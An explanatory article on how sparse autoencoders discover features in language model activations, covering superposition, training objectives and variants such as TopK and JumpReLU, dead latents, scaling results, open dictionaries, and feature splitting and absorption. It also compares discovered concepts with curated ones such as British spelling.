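# Sparse autoencoders and unsupervised feature discovery in language models, and how discovered concepts compare with curated ones

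## What a feature is and what it means to discover one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It is the best-known method of unsupervised feature discovery, in which researchers don't specify what to look for and name the parts only after they are found. Researchers can also start with a concept, collect labelled examples of it and look for its trace inside the model. Both approaches produce a named direction in the model's internal space, which raises the question of whether the discovered directions are as coherent as the ones people chose. Guide Labs' *Discovering human-understandable concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines this question in a language model that the company built with both kinds inside.

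### Tokens, activations and the output matrix

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. The vector that the model holds at one layer for one token is an *activation*. At the last layer the activation summarises the token together with its context, and a single multiplication turns it into a prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write this step as

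ℓ_y = h · W_y

Here h is the final activation and W is the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. W_y is the row for token y, and ℓ_y is that token's score. The further h extends in the direction of W_y, the higher the score and the more probable the token.

*Vocabulary projection* uses the same multiplication to inspect any direction in activation space with little compute. The direction takes the place of h, the multiplication gives every token a score, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens. For a direction from an early layer, the result is only approximate, because later layers can transform the direction before it reaches the output matrix.

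### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most layers contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of units, called *neurons*, that each compute one number. If every neuron stood for one thing, a list of neurons would be a list of the model's features.

Early inspection of neurons was discouraging because some respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the image-recognition model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Vocabulary projection gives a similar impression. Guide Labs projected random neuron directions from three open models, and one from OLMo 2 13B promoted "Deborah", "indiscrim", "recoil",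 "NPC" and "ajar". However, Guide Labs shows only six such directions and has an interest in promoting a rival design.

Several research groups now dispute this picture. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the famous examples had been misread. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, but a technical companion followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction error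 rose by only 2.9%. They also gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons, and it predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. That test was easy because the comparison was with random text, so the description "sport" would pass even if the neuron fired only on golf.

Part of the disagreement may arise because some studies look at what activates a neuron and others at what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

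Even if individual neurons were interpretable, there would still be a great many to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found across 23 open models that larger dense models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models is currently understood.

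The case for sparse autoencoders rested partly on the claim that neurons can't be interpreted, which is weaker now than it was in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. The comparison with curated concepts matters whether the features are neurons or come from an autoencoder, because a neuron that someone describes after looking at it is also a discovered concept.

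### Superposition and features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input or the coming output that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean or a closing bracket being due. Language plausibly has far more such properties than a layer has neurons. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, the model can still represent them because each feature has its own direction in activation space (a mixture of neurons) and these directions can overlap.

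A two-dimensional plane illustrates how this can work. It has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions can fit at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1. Measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along each of the other two gives −0.5. The model can discard these negative values by setting them to zero. If two features are active at strength 1, each measures only 0.5, and if all three are, they cancel out. Overlapping storage therefore works only while few features are active at once. This condition, called *sparsity*, is plausible for language, because most text is not in Korean and most tokens do not need a closing bracket after them.

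Bricken and colleagues write the general case as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation, b a constant offset, each d the direction of one feature and each f that feature's strength on the current token. There are more directions than dimensions, and most strengths are zero. Working back from x to the strengths looks impossible, since there are more unknowns than equations. Sparsity is what makes it feasible. Mathematicians know the problem as compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general.

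The equation depends on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the assumption that a feature is a direction and its strength is the distance along that direction. Good evidence supports this hypothesis in many cases. The classic example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A model trained on moves in the board game Othello at first looked like a counterexample, because Kenneth Li and colleagues could not read the colour of the piece on a square from a direction. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. So a failure to find a direction can mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. The hypothesis may still fail for some features, and other researchers have built methods for features that fill a subspace or a curved surface. Bricken and colleagues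 take no position on whether models are really made of features or features are a convenient description.

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, and the presence of one is weak evidence for the other. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular to each other but their directions do not line up with the neurons, so each neuron responds to several features. Cammarata offers a different account of polysemanticity, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and expands to related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

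### From sparse coding to language models

The mathematics is older than language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program learn a set of elements that it could combine, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of natural photographs. The elements came to resemble the edge detectors in the visual cortex. Engineers in signal processing were working on the same problem, which they called dictionary learning. They let the data determine the building blocks instead of fixing them in advance as waves of set frequencies. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used the idea to make word vectors sparse. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) cites work from all three fields. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, treats sparsity as something brains and artificial intelligence have in common.

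Interest in language models' internal features picked up in 2022, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper showed that superposition can arise on its own when a small network trains on sparse features. It considered building models without superposition as one remedy, but this failed because training can still produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a short calculation. Take a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise must split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires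 for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

The alternative was to leave the model as it was and learn a dictionary of directions from its activations. Several groups tried this with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation from a few active entries. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published their results in 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October of that year. The Anthropic team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They deliberately chose a fairly weak algorithm because they feared that a stronger one might recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model cannot read. By October 2026, Lamsiyah,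 Danilov and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

### British spelling by two routes

A *concept* is a feature with a name that people can understand. Researchers produce a *curated* concept by choosing a name and using labelled examples to find a direction for it, whereas they name a *discovered* concept only after finding its direction. British spelling can be either, depending on whether the name or the direction came first.

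The raw material for the curated route already exists. In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) took words from a list of 1,706 pairs such as vapour/vapor and litre/liter, and placed them in neutral sentences of the form "My preferred words are …, …, and tree". They were testing whether models keep to one convention, but the same sentences could yield a direction for British versus American spelling. A researcher would run the British and American versions through a model, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract the American average from the British one to get a *difference-in-means direction*. The usual alternative is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The neutral sentences matter because a direction built from British and American newspapers would pick up topics such as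 cricket and Parliament along with the spelling.

Concepts can also be discovered without a list drawn up in advance. Guide Labs' model Steerling-8B has about 33,000 concepts that the company trained from labels and about 100,000 more that the model learned during training without labels. British spelling is one of these discovered concepts, though nobody specified it. Learning this convention helps a model predict text. In C4, a large collection of web text, Nielsen and colleagues found that once a British spelling has appeared, the next word from their list of spelling variants is nearly three times as likely to be British as American.

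Guide Labs projected one of the discovered directions into the vocabulary, found "favour", "colour", "analyse", "practise" and "realise" at the top, and then named the concept "British vs American English". The top 18 tokens also include "maths" and "whilst", which a rule about *-our* or *-ise* would not have produced. A separate discovered concept promotes "litres", "tonnes", "councillors", "parcels" and "mosques", and Guide Labs named it "British Units & Institutional Language". "Organise" and "analyse" are in the spelling concept, while "organised" and "analysed" are in the one about units and institutions, a division that a person drawing up a list would be unlikely to make.

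Guide Labs concludes that the model learned a system of spelling rather than individual words, but a model that had memorised each of the eighteen familiar words would produce the same list. Invented words would be a better test. Nielsen and colleagues tried them on T5, an older and much smaller model, and found that its preference for consistent spelling did not reliably extend from real words to invented ones.

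Each route can produce a false positive. Subtracting two averages always gives a direction, even if the model doesn't represent the concept. Projection always gives a list of top tokens, and a person who wants to see a theme in 18 words can often find one.

### Four questions about any feature

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four kinds of success that discussions of sparse autoencoders often merge. A feature can have one without the others.

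A feature is semantically interpretable, in the survey's terminology, if a person can name it. The name is a prediction about when the feature will be active, and it needs testing on new text that includes near misses. For example, a feature for British spelling should be active on "colour" but not on "four" or "hour".

The survey calls a feature's match to something the model represents "recoverability". Researchers can check this directly on synthetic data, where they planted the features themselves, but not in a real language model, where the true features are unknown. Guide Labs points out that a model's activations can be split along infinitely many sets of directions, with no ground truth to favour any one of them.

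A feature is mechanistically faithful if the model uses it, which is hard to establish. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can also edit the feature and see whether the output changes, for instance by removing the British direction to see whether "colour" becomes "color", but a change doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, due to Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, of a direction with two components. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing along the combined direction passes a signal from the first to the second and changes the answer by a route that the model does not otherwise take. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does use may change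 nothing if the model has a backup pathway.

Whether a feature is useful depends on the task. In the survey's example, someone steering a chatbot into Italian wants to strengthen the information about which language a text is written in, while someone building a search engine across languages wants to remove it. Similarly, a publisher with a British house style would want to strengthen the spelling feature, while someone building a search engine that should match "colour" to "color" would want to remove it.

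Vocabulary projection mainly helps answer the first of these questions, because a coherent list of promoted tokens is evidence that a direction has a nameable theme. Steerling-8B is a partial exception. Its concepts sit directly before the output matrix, and Madsen and colleagues designed it so that every token score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. An active concept in Steerling-8B therefore raises the scores of its top tokens. For a direction from the middle of an ordinary model, only an experiment can show whether it does the same.

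## How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Nobody knows the directions of a language model's features, and even with them it would be hard to work out which features are active in a given activation. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions and, at the same time, a quick way to estimate how strongly each feature is active. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of these strengths, and its decoder turns the list back into an activation.

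### One training step

Researchers first run text through the language model and save its activations from one layer. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages, saved the activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that every batch of 8,192 activations came from many different texts. Researchers then train the autoencoder on the saved activations without changing the language model.

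A training step starts with an activation x, a list of n numbers. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

The vector b is a learned offset that starts near the centre of the data. W_enc is a matrix with m rows of n numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. Each row belongs to one *latent*, a unit of the autoencoder. Multiplying the row by x − b gives a score for how far the activation extends in that row's direction. The list c holds one learned bias per latent, which raises or lowers the latent's score, and ReLU then sets negative scores to zero. The result f is a list of m strengths. After training, most are zero on any given token, so researchers call f a sparse code.

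The decoder then computes the reconstruction

x̂ = W_dec f + b

W_dec has m columns of n numbers, and column i is the direction dᵢ that latent i adds to the reconstruction. The columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, the same sum of features as in the superposition hypothesis.

The loss compares the reconstruction with the original:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

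Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The other term is the *L1 penalty*, the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Raising λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The training program averages the loss over the batch, calculates how each entry of W_enc, W_dec, b and c affects it, and changes every entry slightly to lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues repeated this step a million times.

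Researchers would prefer to limit the number of active latents, but that number is hard to train on. It usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. The penalty therefore applies to the sum of the strengths instead. However, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would cut the penalty in half without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every dᵢ at length 1.

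A latent's encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. Bricken and colleagues let the weights differ and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that tilted away from each other, which made the latents easier to tell apart. In Neel Nanda's replication of their work, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and decoder column was 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

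A neural network trained to predict tokens can lower its loss by giving one neuron two meanings. Bricken and colleagues argue that giving a latent two meanings need not help an autoencoder in the same way, because the autoencoder minimises squared error instead. Its objective also does not depend on how a feature affects the language model's output. Researchers can therefore use the output to check the features independently, but the autoencoder could also learn patterns in the text that the model never uses.

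### An example with three directions

The three directions at 120 degrees that illustrated superposition can also serve as a small dictionary. As vectors of length 1, they are

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose training has already found these directions, the encoder rows equal them, and both biases are zero. Let the input be twice the first direction, x = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three rows are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2d₁, which equals the input.

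Now let the input be d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2). The two features interfere, so the scores along d₁ and d₂ are only 0.5 each, and the score along d₃ is −1. The negative score becomes 0, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns ½d₁ + ½d₂, which contains the right two features at half their true size.

The code (1, 1, 0) would rebuild the input perfectly with the same three directions, so the error comes from the encoder and not the dictionary. A slower procedure that searched for the best strengths for each activation separately would find this code. The encoder can't, because it applies one fixed set of measurements to every input. Changing the measurements to correct this error causes errors on other inputs. If the first encoder row were (1, 1/√3), it would measure d₁ as 1 and d₂ as 0, and so read the first feature correctly in d₁ + d₂. But it would measure d₃ as −1, and so miss the first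 feature altogether in d₁ + d₃.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so directions can overlap much less than these three do, but there are also many more directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss recent work that narrows the gap between the encoder and a separate search for each input. They caution that a more accurate search may still not find the features a linguist had in mind.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks strengths

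The L1 penalty causes a different error, which appears even when only one feature is active. Suppose its true strength is 1 and the autoencoder has learned its direction perfectly. If the latent takes the strength a, the squared error is (1 − a)² and the penalty is λa, so training minimises

(1 − a)² + λa

The slope of this expression is −2(1 − a) + λ, which is zero at

a = 1 − λ/2

With λ = 0.2, the best strength is 0.9. The true strength of 1 gives a penalty of 0.2 and no error, whereas 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.18 and a squared error of 0.01, for a lower total of 0.19. In general, the best strength for a feature of true strength s is s − λ/2. Because λ/2 is the same for every feature, weak features lose a larger share of their strength, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears from the code.

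Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They held each trained autoencoder's decoder and set of active latents fixed, then searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's strengths in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, but not in those trained without it. Correcting the strengths improved the reconstructions but closed only part of the gap between the two kinds of autoencoder, so shrinkage can't be the only weakness of the L1 design.

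### Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

Most later designs are meant to keep the code sparse without distorting the strengths of the active latents. In the Gated autoencoder, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed in 2024, one part of the encoder selects the active latents and another estimates their strengths. The sparsity penalty can then apply to the selection without affecting the estimates.

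JumpReLU, from the same group, gives each latent a learned threshold θ. A score z above θ passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. An ordinary ReLU can suppress weak scores only with a negative bias, which also lowers the strong ones. A bias of −0.5, for example, removes a score of 0.3 but also turns 0.8 into 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU removes the 0.3 and keeps the 0.8. The loss for this design can penalise the number of active latents directly:

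L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This brings back the problem that a small change usually leaves the number the same, so there is no useful gradient. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate gradient. The quality of the approximation depends on another setting, the bandwidth.

TopK is simpler. The encoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. Researchers don't have to search for a λ that gives the sparsity they want. In tests on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with dictionary size.

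A drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly k latents on every token, whether a comma or a technical term. It also overfits to the k used in training. When Gao and colleagues let a trained autoencoder activate many more latents than it had in training, its reconstructions became worse. Adding a second loss with a larger k solved this but made reconstructions slightly less accurate at the original k.

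BatchTopK sets a budget of active latents for a whole batch instead of for each token. It keeps the highest scores wherever they occur in the batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. The code for one token shouldn't depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so researchers estimate a fixed threshold to use after training. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that its results against JumpReLU on the model Gemma 2 2B are mixed.

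The ranking of these methods depends partly on which group ranks them. Gao and colleagues, who brought TopK to large language models, found it the best overall. McDougall and colleagues, who work at Google, where JumpReLU autoencoders were developed, consider JumpReLU slightly better. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, because Gao and colleagues tested TopK against ProLU, an earlier threshold design. None of the selection rules removes the interference in the 120-degree example. With the same encoder rows, TopK with k = 2 still encodes d₁ + d₂ as (0.5, 0.5, 0), and so does JumpReLU with any threshold below 0.5.

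Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, which change the dictionary instead of the selection rule. Training adds up the reconstruction losses for a series of nested groups of latents, from the first few alone to the full dictionary. The early latents must therefore reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which encourages them to learn broad features while the later ones learn details. This is meant to reduce absorption, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a broader one in some of the cases the broader one should cover. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a version of this loss for that reason, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

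### Latents that never fire

Training often leaves part of the dictionary unused. If a latent's score is negative on every activation, the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and small changes to its weights wouldn't change that. It therefore receives no gradient and can stay inactive for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues call a latent *dead* if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were alive.

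At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues reset the dead latents, those that had not activated for 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an activation the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They kept the new encoder rows short so the revived latents would respond only weakly at first and not disturb the others. This produced more features that seemed interpretable, although each reset caused a sudden jump in the loss.

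Gao and colleagues used two measures to reduce the number of dead latents. The first uses the 512 or so highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live latents, e = x − x̂, and adds the squared error of this reconstruction to the loss with a weight of 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient again and increases training compute by about 10%. The second starts each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.

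A dictionary with few dead latents can still contain many that aren't useful. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were active on roughly one token in 10 million. Almost none were interpretable, and they concluded that the cluster was a by-product of training. Nanda's replication had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired together on one input.

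Some latents have the opposite problem and are active on too many tokens to be informative about any one of them. The two most frequent latents in Gao and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 small were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. One grew stronger towards the end of the text and the other towards the beginning. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent latents and could eliminate every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. This may not always be an improvement, because Gao and colleagues found the same two position latents in autoencoders of different sizes, trained in different ways, which suggests that GPT-2 small does represent position with features that are active on a large share of tokens.

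### Measuring the reconstruction

Researchers usually describe a trained autoencoder with one measure of sparsity and two of accuracy. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than that guess. The *added loss* is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction.

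The added loss is hard to judge without a point of comparison. Researchers often compare it with the loss from replacing the activation with zeros. By that standard, the 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the lost performance. But zeros do so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to predict as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. The answer was 10% of GPT-4's training compute, which gives a much better idea of how much the autoencoder leaves out.

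The two measures of accuracy can also diverge. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B at L0 values of 80 and 160. Raising L0 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. Some small errors in the reconstructed activation must therefore be important for the output.

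The damage reconstructions do also depends on where in the model the activations come from, but the evidence conflicts on where it is greatest. He and colleagues found the most damage at the output of the attention sublayer, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. McDougall and colleagues found the most in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every part of every layer adds its output. The studies used different models and took the attention activations from different points, McDougall and colleagues before the sublayer's final multiplication and He and colleagues after it.

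McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their autoencoders to preserve the model's output as well as reconstruct the activation. The added loss term measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This should favour latents that matter for prediction over those that only help to copy the activation.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, but its dictionary would have no structure to interpret. Bricken and colleagues wanted a single metric for choosing the best dictionary. They tried a measure of total information, but it didn't correspond to sparsity or to how interpretable the features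 seemed, so they went back to inspecting features by hand alongside several rough indicators. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

The 2023 work used small models. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer. Cunningham's group studied a six-layer model and reported that the autoencoder's features were substantially more interpretable than the model's neurons. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model, partly because of the cost. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary 100 times as wide as an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the language model itself.

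In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, compared with 131,072 in the company's dictionary from October 2023. Many of the features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to images even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

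Gao and colleagues followed in June with the GPT-4 autoencoder, which they trained on 40 billion tokens. They took activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features that weren't yet specialised for predicting the next token. They also trained many smaller autoencoders to learn how the error depends on size. For GPT-4, they fitted the normalised error L to the number of latents n and the number active k:

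L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The Greek letters are constants estimated from the results. The first exponential shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second depends only on k and sets the minimum error. With these estimates and 32 active latents (k = 32), the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 latents and about 0.36 for a million. No number of latents would bring it below about 0.20.

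The error floor surprised Gao and colleagues. One explanation they offer is that activations also contain noise or structure other than sparse features, which would be much harder to model. Larger dictionaries also need more data to train fully. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents needed about four and a half times as much data. The group didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to that point.

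Larger language models also need larger dictionaries. At a fixed k, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on the bigger models in the GPT-4 family. When they looked at random activating examples instead of only the strongest, they also judged many of the features still too mixed, especially in GPT-4.

### The open dictionaries of 2025 and 2026

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed models, so outside researchers can't run new experiments on their activations and depend instead on dictionaries for models with public weights. The largest recent set is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December for its Gemma 3 models. Alibaba's Qwen team followed in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). In June, He and colleagues, also mostly at Alibaba, described a third set and promised to release its weights in the following months.

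| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | McDougall and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* | He and colleagues |
| Language models | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35 billion parameters | Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Activations | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, every layer | Residual stream, every layer | The same three sites as Gemma Scope 2, every layer; for the 8-billion model, nine residual-stream layers |
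| Latents per dictionary | About 16,000 and 262,000; up to a million at four depths | 32,000 to 128,000 | About 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Target L0 | 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 | 80 or 160 |
| Selection rule | JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |

Even the widest of these dictionaries is much smaller than the closed ones of 2024. The developers used their compute to cover every layer of several models, which lets researchers follow a feature through the network or compare models of different sizes. For most work on finding or steering features, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of 262,000 latents with 30 to 60 active, not the largest ones.

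Gemma Scope 2 combines several of the newer techniques. Besides the Matryoshka loss and the limit on frequent latents, McDougall and colleagues replaced the usual sparsity penalty with

λ(2/T)(N − T)²

where N is the number of active latents and T is the target. The penalty grows when N is below the target as well as above it, so training settles near the chosen L0. The dictionaries for the chat models began as copies of those for the base models. McDougall and colleagues then trained them further on conversations, for which they took users' prompts from public collections and had the Gemma models write the replies.

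The Qwen team largely followed the recipe of Gao and colleagues, using TopK and the same 1/32 weight for the dead-latent loss, and reported almost no dead latents in nearly all of the dictionaries. It had to discard some extremely large activations, mostly from the first token of a text, because a few such values can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in a squared error. For its mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network on each token, the team also trained dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activation, four times the usual ratio, to capture finer features.

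The sets also differ in how closely others could reproduce them. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope use their companies' own pretraining text. He and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and needed only 14 graphics processors. Educational web pages contain few conversations, so they give the autoencoder few examples of features that appear mainly in conversations, which makes it less useful for studying how chat models behave. Google DeepMind's team has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and offers Gemma Scope 2 mainly as a tool for others.

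## Why learned features can differ from the model's own

Very different dictionaries can give about equally accurate reconstructions and equally sparse codes. An autoencoder can therefore do well in training and still separate the language model's features incorrectly.

### Feature splitting

The mildest mismatch is in the level of detail. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and strings that encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to tokens that start with a capital L and another to tokens that start with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a serious problem,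 because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may suit a given task.

A larger sparse autoencoder can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as adding detail to what the smaller one captures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took latents from a large autoencoder for GPT-2 small and added them one at a time to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller autoencoder had been missing that information. If it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already had the information and the added latent duplicated it. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

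Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with coloured shapes. A dictionary with three colour latents and three shape latents can describe any of nine coloured shapes, with two latents active each time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time. The training objective favours this sparser code if the dictionary has room for the extra latents, even though it leaves no latent for "blue".

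### How absorption lowers the penalty

Combining independent features, such as colours and shapes, takes extra latents. If one feature never appears without another, the two can merge without extra latents.

Let p be the direction of a parent feature that is active on words starting with S, and c the direction of a child feature that is active only on the word "short". Suppose p and c are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The activation is then p on most words that start with S and p + c on "short".

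A person would want one latent for each feature. Both latents would then be active at strength 1 on "short". The reconstruction would be exact, and the strengths would add up to 2.

Now replace the child's direction with the merged direction (p + c)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1. On "short", this latent can rebuild the activation alone, with strength √2:

√2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c

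The reconstruction is still exact, but the strengths now add up to only √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries have zero squared error, so the merged one has the lower total loss because its L1 penalty is smaller.

The encoder can easily produce this code. If the parent latent's encoder row is p − c, its score is 1 on most S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". If the merged latent's row is √2c, its score is 0 on most S words and √2 on "short". The parent latent then responds to words that start with S, except "short". Chanin and colleagues named this *feature absorption*, because the more specific latent absorbs some of the cases the general one would otherwise respond to.

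Absorption can also be partial. If the child latent's direction is proportional to c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (a full merger), the strengths on "short" add up to

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

The sum falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so every small step towards the merger lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove that the same holds for decoder directions of any length, where the sum falls from 2 to 1.

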